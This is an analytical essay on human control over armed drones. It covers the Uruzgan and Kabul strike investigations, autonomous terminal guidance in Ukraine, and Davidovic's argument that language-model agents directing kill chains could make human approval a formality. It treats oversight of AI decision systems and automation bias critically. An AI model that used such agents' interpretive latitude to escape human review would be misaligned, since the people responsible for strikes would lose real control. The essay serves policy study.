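An officer with what American forces call target engagement authority gives the final approval. For a planned target, this officer may be in a distant headquarters with days to think. When a target appears suddenly, the force goes through the same steps much faster, and the officer may be a commander on the ground whose own troops are in danger. The Dutch ministry wanted armed Reapers mainly for sudden targets, which leave people the least time to check.

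After a strike is approved, the pilot and sensor operator can still refuse a clearly unlawful order or ask to wait if, for example, a bus stops nearby. According to Geographical Imaginations (2023), a website by the geographer Derek Gregory, American personnel watching a Reaper's video reportedly delayed a strike on a planner until his wife and children had left the compound. Although crews can respond to what they see, they may know little about the intelligence that made someone a target.

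Once a laser-guided missile is in the air, the crew can steer it away by moving the laser spot. If a child runs to the door ten seconds before impact, the picture takes up to a second to reach the crew, who need perhaps two or three seconds to notice, understand and react. Their command takes up to another second to reach the aircraft. That leaves five or six seconds for the missile to turn, and the crew needs somewhere safe to send it, such as a field beside the house rather than a crowded street. There is no time to consult a commander, so the crew decides alone. Moving the laser does not redirect a bomb released on satellite coordinates, as one of the Dutch munitions can be.

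Afterwards, analysts assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and commands use the results to adjust later operations. A camera can show a collapsed roof but not always who was under it, so a proper count of casualties may require people on the ground. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) found that U.S. Central Command followed its procedures before strikes but could do better at documenting, reporting and assessing civilian casualties. Assessment after a strike comes too late for the people already harmed, but it is the main chance to avoid repeating a mistake.

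### Ekelhof's case for looking at the whole process

Staff and commanders select targets in several phases, many of them before any aircraft takes off. Ekelhof concludes that the debate about human control concentrates on the wrong moment, because diplomats and campaigners usually treat selecting and attacking a target as functions of the weapon.

Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that even weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, if a state follows steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapons.

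Ekelhof's view supports the Dutch ministry's conclusion but weakens the reasons it gave. A Dutch strike would normally go through many human checks, but the ministry's letter mentioned only the crew's steering of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Members of parliament could have judged that conclusion better if the ministry had told them who would identify targets, how long a crew would normally watch before attacking and who would look for civilians.

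A critic could reply to Ekelhof that when many people share a decision, none of them may be responsible for it. An analyst may assume that the commander has other intelligence, while the commander assumes that the analysts have looked for children and the crew assumes that both have done their jobs. Each can act reasonably on what the others report, and people can die even if no one made a mistake serious enough to punish. Ekelhof partly agrees. She writes that spreading responsibility creates more chances to apply checks, but also that such a complex process is prone to human error. She warns that accountability could suffer further if armed forces add software to the process without thinking through the effects.

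Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call Dutch policy on autonomous weapons "deeply problematic" to the extent that it lets a weapon operate without human restraint after deployment, especially where civilians are present. The objection does not apply directly to a Reaper, because its crew keeps watching, but it explains why the last person in the chain still matters when the scene changes after planning is over.

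Ekelhof is right that the people in a targeting process can together know more than any one of them. This helps only if what one person sees reaches the person who decides, and in two American attacks it did not.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Early that morning, helicopters took off with American special forces for an operation with Afghan soldiers in Uruzgan, a province in southern Afghanistan. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) gives the takeoff time as 2.45 a.m. and describes the helicopters' escort, a crewed AC-130 gunship. A Predator crew at an air force base in Nevada spotted three vehicles on a main road about 11 kilometres from the troops, who were tracking insurgents near the village of Khod.

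The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* reports from the American investigation that the vehicles carried 30 civilians. The special forces thought the vehicles belonged to a Taliban force trying to outflank them. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that two children had been seen among the vehicles before the attack. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and he called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional".

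At 5.31 a.m. the gunship's commander warned that the aircraft was near its fuel limit and could stay only five more minutes unless it was going to fire, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. Its departure would have made the ground commander depend even more on the Predator's reports.

The ground commander ordered the attack, and army Kiowa helicopters, with pilots on board, fired missiles and rockets at the convoy. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. According to the peace activist David Swanson, survivors put the number of dead at 23, while the American military put it at 15 or 16.

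The ground commander made the final decision, based on a wrong identification that others had made and failed to correct. The commander was several kilometres from the convoy, while the Predator crew had hours of video but no authority to order the attack. The command posts between them should have tested the crew's account. McHale found that these posts functioned poorly and failed to give the commander the necessary "evidence and analysis", according to Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*.

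The official findings spread the blame beyond the drone crew, who received most of it in news reports. The U.S. Air Force's *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) lists problems of communication, experience and decision-making that also involved special operations forces and operations centres in Afghanistan. This wider account is more convincing, because one bad report should not be enough to make a targeting process fail. Blaming only the crew would also leave out the helicopter pilots, who were much closer to the convoy than anyone in Nevada and whose presence did not prevent the attack.

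### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The last known American drone strike before the withdrawal from Afghanistan was based on far more surveillance. On 26 August an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. In the 36 hours before the strike, American leaders at the airport and in a strike cell in Qatar received more than 60 reports of imminent threats. Some of the reports were contradictory, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

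The strike cell, a team that directed drones over Afghanistan from outside the country, had up to six Reapers available to watch a compound that intelligence linked to Islamic State. A white Corolla stopped there at 8.52 a.m., and the cell followed it for the next eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer working for an American aid group. The table shows how the military interpreted what it saw. It is based on the Central Command briefing and on *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), for which Khan obtained 66 pages of the first investigation.

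| What the military saw | How it interpreted this | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|
| The driver collecting a bag at the suspected compound | Contact with Islamic State | Ahmadi was picking up his employer's laptop |
| An indirect route with many stops | An attempt to avoid surveillance | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully loading the car | Explosives | They were loading water canisters |
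| A man shutting a gate behind the car | An accomplice | Someone was letting Ahmadi into the courtyard |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | A propane tank had ignited |

Each interpretation was possible, and each made the next one seem more likely. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led a second investigation, called this confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new evidence to an existing belief. He explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* that a handover of a computer bag looked suspicious because the airport bomber had used one. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, commanders did not know that one of the car's regular stops was the aid group's office. They might have seen the day differently if they had.

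Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and that the mistake was linking it to a particular house and car. Later events support his view. The day after the strike, Islamic State fired rockets at the airport from about 200 metres away from the suspected compound, and Times journalists identified the vehicle they used as a white Toyota. The Americans had been looking for the right kind of car in the right neighbourhood, but they followed the wrong one.

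Ahmadi backed the car into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport at 4.51 p.m. A Hellfire missile hit it at 4.53. The cell had reported two adult men at the scene. The strike killed ten people, three men and seven children, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, gave the children's ages as between two and 16 when it published the victims' names.

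McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours. A few minutes later he said that the imminent threat had left no time to study the normal pattern of life around the target. These statements are easier to reconcile if the first is about the car and the second is about the courtyard. The cell had only about two minutes between the car's arrival there and the explosion to find out who else was present.

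The planners tried to protect civilians by setting the missile to explode inside the car and waiting until the car had stopped. They expected the courtyard walls to shield pedestrians in the street, but the walls also made the courtyard hard to see into. A later review of the video showed a few partly hidden figures moving there, and Said found evidence that a child was present two minutes before the launch. Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that he stressed his team had studied the footage over weeks, while the strike team had hours.

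The people involved also had trouble sharing information. The support teams operating the aircraft could add context for the strike cell only through a secure text chat, which was poorly suited to raising urgent doubts. A CIA drone, which the military did not control, was also following the car. Khan confirmed that it observed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. Even an immediate warning would have had to pass from the CIA to the military and then to the Reaper's crew before the missile hit.

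The wrong identification in the morning made the strike possible, but the decision to fire at 4.53 was probably the worst mistake. One participant told investigators that by then new intelligence pointed to an attack the following day. The team went ahead because it feared losing track of the car. That was a real risk in a city, and the car was only a short drive from the airport. But the new intelligence had weakened the main reason to hurry, and a few more minutes of watching might have revealed the children.

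The review after the strike also went wrong. Members of the strike team learned within 20 minutes that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that three children were dead, and an officer told two senior commanders in Afghanistan. Yet Central Command announced that day that it had "no indications" of civilian deaths. According to Good Morning America, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" three days later, saying it had followed the protocols meant to protect civilians. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after a Times investigation found no evidence of explosives.

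### What the two attacks imply for human control

The Kabul strike passes the test in the Dutch letter. A crew steered the Reaper continuously, and qualified people decided to fire under rules of engagement that Said found understandable in the circumstances. At least 22 people took a direct part, by his count of those he interviewed. They were still wrong about who was in the car and the courtyard.

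A civilian death does not by itself prove that human control has failed. A defender of the Dutch position could argue that the standard requires a reasonable decision rather than a correct one, that people make honest mistakes with every weapon, and that Said found no violation of the law of war. This argument is less convincing here because some of the missing information was available to people or cameras involved in the operation. Article 36's original account required adequate information about the target and its surroundings, and two minutes of watching a partly hidden courtyard did not provide it. Legality is also a weak test of human control, because the law makes allowances for what commanders could reasonably have known at the time.

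Said cautioned against drawing wider conclusions from a strike he considered unique, carried out in a city under extreme pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods of the whole American drone programme. The time pressure was certainly unusual, but people had misread evidence in a similar way 11 years earlier in Uruzgan, where a drone crew also expected an attack and discounted signs of civilians. Both cases are well known because they ended in disaster. They show how people can lose informed control of a strike even when they still decide whether to fire, but not how often this happens.

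The attempts to assign responsibility support much of the reply to Ekelhof. McKenzie declared himself "fully responsible" for the Kabul strike, but when asked who had ordered it, he said the strike cell commander held the authority. Geographical Imaginations states instead that the ground force commander gave the final authorisation. The Intercept (2021) reports that Said did not recommend criminal discipline for anyone and left it to the chain of command to consider lesser measures such as dismissal or retraining. Daphne Eviatar, Amnesty International USA's security director, is quoted in its *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) as calling it insufficient to say that "mistakes were made".

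Punishing the crew would have made the pilot and sensor operator a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for beliefs that had built up all day among analysts and commanders. A better approach is to make a particular person responsible for each check before a strike, so that one named officer has to confirm who has looked for civilians, for how long and with what view. Said recommended steps in this direction: procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission and a review of how teams check for civilians. In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan that included training on cognitive bias and teams to assess civilian harm.

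### The pilot of a crewed jet

The Dutch ministry's comparison with crewed aircraft is mostly accurate. A Dutch F-35 pilot in the same NATO operation would work under the same mandate and rules of engagement, attack targets from the same list, and depend on the same estimates, lawyers and commanders. The pilot would learn little about who is inside a building by flying over it.

Even when on the scene, a jet pilot can depend on other people to judge whether civilians are present, as happened in an American attack at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019. According to the military statement reproduced in Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike Annotated*, Syrian partner forces under fire asked for help, and an F-15 was the only armed strike aircraft left in the area. The partner forces reported the area clear of civilians, and the nearest American special forces reported that they could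 see none. A strike cell then authorised the F-15 to drop two 2,000-pound bombs and one 500-pound bomb. After the New York Times questioned that account, the Pentagon ordered a new investigation.

The problem was common in the wider air war. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon reports of civilian casualties from strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* describes a pattern of flawed intelligence and rushed targeting in these reports. Ekelhof cites a similar conclusion from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation that studied operational data on drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The Center found that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire process, including planning and training, not only on the type of aircraft.

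A Reaper can often stay airborne long enough for its crew to wait for a family to leave, while a jet pilot runs short of fuel much sooner. But a jet pilot who guides a bomb by laser can react without a satellite delay if a child appears. A team that has spent eight hours building a case against a driver may also find it harder to drop the case than a pilot who has just arrived. However, as in Uruzgan, a new pilot who knows only what the team reports is unlikely to correct the team's mistakes.

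The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the Dutch letter. A Reaper strike can be under as much human control as an F-35 strike, and with enough time it may be under more. A strike by either aircraft can fall short of the standard, because a qualified pilot in a cockpit can be as badly informed as a qualified crew on the ground.

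## How software can move the decision after a system is armed

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people chose the targets, though they misread the evidence. Some critics of armed drones argue that people will not keep making that choice. An armed, remotely piloted aircraft already carries a camera, a computer and a weapon, and a radio link connects them to the person who chooses the target. An enemy can jam the link and skilled operators are scarce, so an armed force gains by giving more of the operator's work to software. It can make that change through a software update, without a parliamentary vote.

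The ministers and legislators who wanted to arm their drones replied that remote control and autonomy are separate choices. In a 2019 speech, Florence Parly, the French defence minister, refused to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. The Dutch and Belgian plans for armed drones also left those decisions with people. On this view, a vote for missiles gives a crew the means to attack, and the government would have to make another decision to let software choose the targets.

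The reply is logically right, since a laser-guided missile works without software that picks targets. The American record also supports it. A quarter of a century after the first Predator fired a Hellfire, the crews of its successor, the Reaper, still mark each target by hand. But the critics are making a prediction about incentives, and the Reaper has mostly flown where nobody could jam it or shoot it down, which makes its record a much easier test of the reply than the war in Ukraine.

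### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

Most short-range attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters with explosives that a pilot steers into a target while watching video through goggles. Jammers flood the frequencies that carry the commands and the video. Both armies put jammers around the most valuable targets, so a drone often loses contact with its pilot just before it reaches the target.

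A December 2025 New York Times report describes an attack on a warehouse in the border village of Borysivka, where jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa and his navigator compared the camera picture with a map, agreed that they had the right building, locked the drone onto it and flicked a switch. The link failed during the dive, but the drone still hit the building.

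Jamming gives armies a reason to stop depending on radio, but it does not by itself force them to automate the choice of target. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so the pilot can steer until impact and no jammer can interfere. The cable does limit the drone's range, and it can snag.

The shortage of people is a better reason to automate that choice. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Ukrainian officers and manufacturers say their army must replace soldiers with unmanned systems because Russia heavily outnumbers it. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, while ordinary FPV pilots need many hours of flying. Russian units also hunt drone operators, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia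 are getting closer*, so Ukraine has reason to use fewer operators and keep them far from the front.

Almost every short-range attack drone needs its own pilot for a flight that often takes more than 20 minutes. A Ukrainian system called Pasika lets one person send dozens of drones to a waiting area, where pilots take over one at a time for the attack. For one person to attack with all of them at once, software would have to do the final steering and probably assign the targets.

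Both incentives are weaker for the states that argued longest about arming. The Netherlands will have eight Reapers and a trained squadron to fly them. In a war with Russia, jamming would threaten the Reapers' satellite links, but air defences would threaten the slow aircraft at least as much, and better targeting software would not protect them from that. A government in that position would be more likely to buy a different weapon than to automate its Reapers.

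Adding autonomy is also harder on a Reaper than on a quadcopter. On a Reaper, software would have to aim the laser as well as choose the target, and the owner would need American consent and new certification. A quadcopter needs a small add-on computer. CSIS describes guidance modules that Ukrainian companies fit to FPV drones, long-range drones and the gun turrets of ground robots.

### What the pilot chooses and what the drone does

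The most common use of AI on these drones is terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight after the pilot has marked a target. The Times watched a test of Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flew the drone by hand until its camera showed a car, placed a square cursor over the car and selected "pixel lock". He then lifted his hands from the controls, and the drone dived at the moving car. The software was following a patch of the image, which it could do without identifying the patch as a tank, a bus or a house.

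In that test, the pilot was able to take back control just before impact because the link still worked. When he turned the drone around, the software briefly offered him a lock on the van he was sitting in.

The table compares this arrangement with an ordinary FPV drone and with the drones Russia sent against the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, as Ukrainian investigators described them.

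| Task | Ordinary FPV drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Zaporizhzhia drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the place to attack | Person | Person | Person |
| Choosing the object to hit | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Steering the final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Calling off the attack late | Pilot, if the link works | Pilot, if the link works | Nobody |

CSIS puts the success rate of ordinary drones at around 10 to 20 per cent, and around 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation. It also found that autonomous navigation often lets units use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which saves far more money than a small computer costs. However, the figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target counts as a success.

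Ukraine's defence ministry has since run a more careful trial, which it reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (September 2026). Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to lock on from at least 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six companies achieved the required two hits. The trial supports the claim that terminal guidance works against a moving vehicle, at least without enemy fire. It does not show whether the software can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, because the pilot was responsible for doing that.

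Terminal guidance at first spread more slowly than its supporters hoped, then quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on half of the drones it bought in 2025. At the end of that year, drones under full human control were still far more common, although NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that larger fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began to hit Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring of 2026. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September, but it gives no starting number.

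Throughout this growth, the ministry has maintained that a person decides on each strike. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (March 2026) also found that AI in the war was still mainly "human-in-the-loop". The ministers' reply therefore holds up better in Ukraine than one might expect, because even under severe pressure the army handed steering to software first and mostly left the choice of target to people.

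### Drones that pick the target themselves

The choice of target has also begun to shift towards software, some of which now finds objects and marks them for the pilot. Martyshchenko (2026), reporting for Radio Svoboda, quotes praise for a system that can detect a target a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot may not see it at all. The pilot still approves the attack, but a pilot who cannot make out the target is relying on the software to identify it. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes long-range drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite pictures, then analyse live video to identify military equipment on the final approach.

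On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe that nobody was steering it. The drones, a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Each contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The software was not encrypted, so the experts could see which kinds of object it was trained to attack. They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a filling station, where it selected its final target, such as propane tanks.

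The evidence for autonomy is good but comes almost entirely from one side of the war. Reporters saw and photographed two similar drones, but the published article did not show the wreck of the one that killed the three people. The common description "fully autonomous" may also overstate the software's role. If the experts are right, a person chose to attack a filling station in a city, and software chose the spot to hit. The people there might still have died if a pilot had picked the tanks. But because the drone had no antenna, nobody could call off the attack after seeing who was there.

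An earlier Ukrainian test reportedly went further. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that the 2024 test used drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and says the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers while in a setting called "Terminator mode". If the account is accurate, the people who launched the drones chose only the area, but it depends heavily on one industry source and remains unconfirmed.

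Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. This is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's statement that a human makes the decision to strike, unless the statement covers only the systems the ministry buys in large numbers.

### Changes that arrive as an update

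NORDA's module shows how much a software update can add to hardware that soldiers already own. Early versions could guide a drone only over the last 400 metres and only against stationary objects. By the summer of 2025, the fifth version could chase moving targets and lock on from 2,000 metres. A small quadcopter flies at up to about 110 kilometres an hour, and at that speed it covers 400 metres in 13 seconds and 2,000 metres in a little over a minute. If the link fails straight after the lock, the pilot cannot react to anything that happens in that time. The longer flight leaves enough time for a family to come out of a house and get into a car, whereas a street may not change much in 13 seconds.

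The pilot chose the target in both versions, so the label "in the loop" fits both, but the update increased the time without control about fivefold.

A manufacturer may not need to write an update. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that automatically detect and track people. Its representative told the BBC that the guns have no automatic shooting option because the software might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian one, but added, "We can enable it" (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). The Bumblebee can already work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026).

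*Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Christian Enemark's March 2023 evidence to a British parliamentary committee, argues that human control over a weapon is less meaningful if an operator can hand a critical function to AI by flicking a switch, because people change their choices more easily than they change a machine's design. This usefully corrects the ministers' reply. Remote control and autonomy are different choices, but on a weapon with such a switch, a corporal may be able to choose autonomy during a battle.

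As far as public rules go, no parliament votes on a software update, but this supports the critics' case less than they suggest, since Ukraine's parliament did not vote separately on putting explosives on quadcopters either. In peacetime, an air force still has to test and certify new weapons software, and its suppliers may object. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to remove restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. But a supplier can refuse only for its own product, and a ministry can look for another supplier.

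Most parliaments control weapons by approving spending, so they can easily miss changes made through software. The Bundestag's budget committee, for example, has long had to approve German defence contracts worth more than €25 million. An update that lets a weapon choose its own targets could cost much less than that, or be included in a maintenance contract at no extra charge.

### Germany's loitering munitions

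Germany took eight years to approve 140 missiles for five leased drones. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved a first order of loitering munitions, worth €540 million, from two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. According to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), a dpa news agency report, Germany plans to buy tens of thousands of these weapons, and its brigade in Lithuania will receive the first. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, whose party, the SPD, had blocked armed drones in 2020, called the vote an "important step".

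Two differences explain much of the contrast. Loitering munitions have no unarmed version, so members could not agree to buy them and put off the question of weapons. And in 2026 the government was preparing to defend NATO territory against Russia, while the earlier debate mostly concerned operations in Afghanistan and Mali. People who worried about killing without risk in a distant country had less reason to object to stopping tanks in Lithuania.

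But autonomy is a much bigger issue with the new weapons than it was with the Heron TP. Helsing says its HX-2 can search for, re-identify and attack a target without a continuous data link, while a person stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. The difference between "in" and "on" matters because a munition with a person only "on the loop" can select a target itself, and nobody can stop it if the link is down. German policy rejects lethal weapons that are entirely outside human control, but it does not rule out either arrangement.

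The Bundestag attached detailed conditions to a few armed drones whose crews steer every missile. Looser conditions would be odd for tens of thousands of munitions that can finish an attack on their own. Members could first ask which of the two arrangements the contract allows and who may change it.

### Australia's MQ-28

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a jet that Boeing developed in Australia to fly alongside crewed aircraft, was unarmed when it first flew. On 8 December 2025, over the Woomera test range in South Australia, one fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile and destroyed a target drone. A crewed Super Hornet fighter had found and tracked the target and shared the data, and the crew of an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft had then authorised the MQ-28 to attack.

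A person approved the shot in the test, so software did not take over the decision, but the test shows how little of the work on such an aircraft is left to people. Thirtyacre found that satellite delay handicaps a remote pilot in a dogfight, so a combat jet has to do its own manoeuvring, while the person only assigns tasks and gives permission. In a fight between jets, permission may have to come within seconds, perhaps from someone who is also flying an aircraft. An air force would then have a strong incentive to give permission in advance.

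The risk to civilians would probably be smaller than in a city. Enemark distinguishes "cluttered" surroundings from "low-clutter" ones, such as most of the sky and sea, where software can recognise legitimate targets more easily and there are few bystanders. Few people would worry about an MQ-28 that was allowed to shoot down any cruise missile in a closed area. More would worry if the same aircraft carried a bomb, even if its flight software were identical.

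### Software that proposes targets

A drone can stay under a pilot's complete control while software elsewhere determines what the pilot sees. Decision-support systems search video, intercepted calls and other data, and rank or recommend targets for people to approve. Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month, identifies targets and places them on a map. No staff could watch that much video, so the software finds targets that people would miss, but nobody will look at the things it passes over.

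Human approval gives more protection the more often people reject bad advice. Linda Skitka and colleagues, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had a mostly reliable automated aid, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the volunteers who had it missed the event much more often than those without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it, and psychologists call both errors automation bias.

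In a larger test with a military theme, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly sceptical of an algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training can help, but that a short course may lead people to trust the algorithm too much. Both studies used volunteers who had nothing at stake, so they show that the tendency exists but are weak evidence of how strong it is in a headquarters.

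The best-known wartime account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the army knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, they were approving targets almost automatically. Automation bias would explain only part of this, because commanders who allow 20 seconds for a check already expect it to change few decisions.

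### Agents that decide what to look for

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks newer software will leave people with even less to judge. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), she examines AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents take a goal in plain language, break it into steps, use tools such as databases and sensors, check the results and try again.

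She gives the example of a commander who says a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. Programmers of older systems had to anticipate such a request, but an agent can work out for itself what would count as evidence, send a drone for a closer look, and detect that three cameras have picked up a blue like the hostage's clothing.

The agent takes over what Davidovic calls initiative and interpretation. It decides which sensor to rely on, when it has enough evidence and whether to ask a person. It also turns the commander's instructions into smaller goals, which it may reorder as events change. Because it keeps information from earlier missions, it can respond differently to two situations that look the same to an officer.

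Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgement must be part of the explanation for why a particular target was hit. An officer's final approval of a strike can fail this test. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges a suspect after the police pass on the evidence against him but leave out a solid alibi. The wrongful charge is explained mainly by what the police left out. She argues that the officer's approval is "little more than window-dressing" if an agent has selected and combined the evidence.

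The comparison is persuasive, but it also applies to human staff. Officers have always depended on what others choose to tell them, as the ground commander in Uruzgan depended on the Predator crew. But investigators could question that crew and establish what it had seen and ignored. A software agent's records might be more complete than a crew's memory, but its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, and the same request may produce a different answer when repeated.

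Davidovic's conclusion is therefore strongest where an officer sees only the agent's summary. It is weaker if the officer has the original video and time to watch it, as analysts might with a suspected rocket store they have studied for weeks. In reply to a similar objection, she argues that people cannot follow an agent's work in real time without the help of another AI tool. That is probably true when the agent is processing data from thousands of sensors along a front, but it is less obviously true when the agent is monitoring one house.

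She also acknowledges that nobody outside the armed forces knows how far such agents have come. Anduril's Lattice, which combines data from many sensors and can recommend actions, uses AI, but there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. The Pentagon clearly intends to use agents, though. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 calls for them in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later its innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in ordinary language.

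Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She thinks governments should stop treating human approval as their main safeguard where it no longer affects the outcome, and should invest in testing and in fixed limits that a language model cannot reinterpret. She still sees value in human control over simpler software, including the object recognition on one-way attack drones.

### What should count as a new threshold

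Arming a drone is easy to notice because someone has to buy missiles, but its software changes all the time. CSIS reports that target-recognition models need continuous updates to keep up with enemy camouflage and decoys. If every new version needed a full legal review and a vote, the army would either fly with outdated software or turn the review into a formality.

Governments would do better to set limits when they first approve a weapon, and to make a new decision only when an update would exceed those limits. The Pentagon's directive already does roughly this for autonomous weapons. It requires new senior approval if changes to the algorithms, targets or surroundings substantially alter the risks. The limits should cover four kinds of change.

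| Change | Example | Legal review | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Software selects the target, which the pilot used to do | Full | Vote |
| Class of target | From armoured vehicles to people | Full | Vote |
| Area | From a trench line to a town | Of the new surroundings | Informed |
| Time without contact | From 13 seconds to a minute | If beyond the approved limit | Informed |

A change of function is the clearest threshold, because it takes away from people the decision that governments promised to leave with them. Changes to what happens when the operator does nothing should count as changes of function. Enemark distinguishes a "green-light" arrangement, in which the weapon waits for a person to approve the attack, from a "red-light" one, in which it attacks unless a person objects in time. An update could turn one into the other by changing a single default, and the screen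 might look almost the same.

Training software to recognise a new class of target matters nearly as much. Software can recognise tanks from above by their shape, which few civilian objects share, but a person's shape reveals little about whether he is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. Software that attacks people has to make that distinction. Retraining a drone to recognise people may require no new parts, in which case inspectors examining the airframe would see no sign of the change.

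Area and time are matters of degree, so any exact limit on them will be somewhat arbitrary. They also depend on each other, since a minute without contact over open sea is safer than ten seconds over a market. They therefore suit a legal review and a report to parliament better than a vote. But governments should not treat them as minor, because enough small extensions could turn a drone that finishes a pilot's attack into one that searches for and attacks targets on its own, even if no single update looked important.

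Armed forces can fairly object that published limits would help the enemy. If Russia knew that a munition aborted its attack after a minute without contact, it would jam the munition for longer. A parliamentary committee can set these limits behind closed doors, just as Germany's approved the secret missile for the Heron TP. Another objection is that a country under attack cannot wait for a vote. It could install an urgent update first and bring it to parliament within a fixed period, and the update would lapse unless members confirmed it.

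An approved limit is useful only if the weapon enforces it. If soldiers can switch on automatic firing from a menu, the vote does little to restrict its use. The ministry could require the manufacturer to leave the function out or lock it so that only a named authority can enable it. It could also keep a record of each software version flown, which would let investigators establish which one was running when a strike went wrong.

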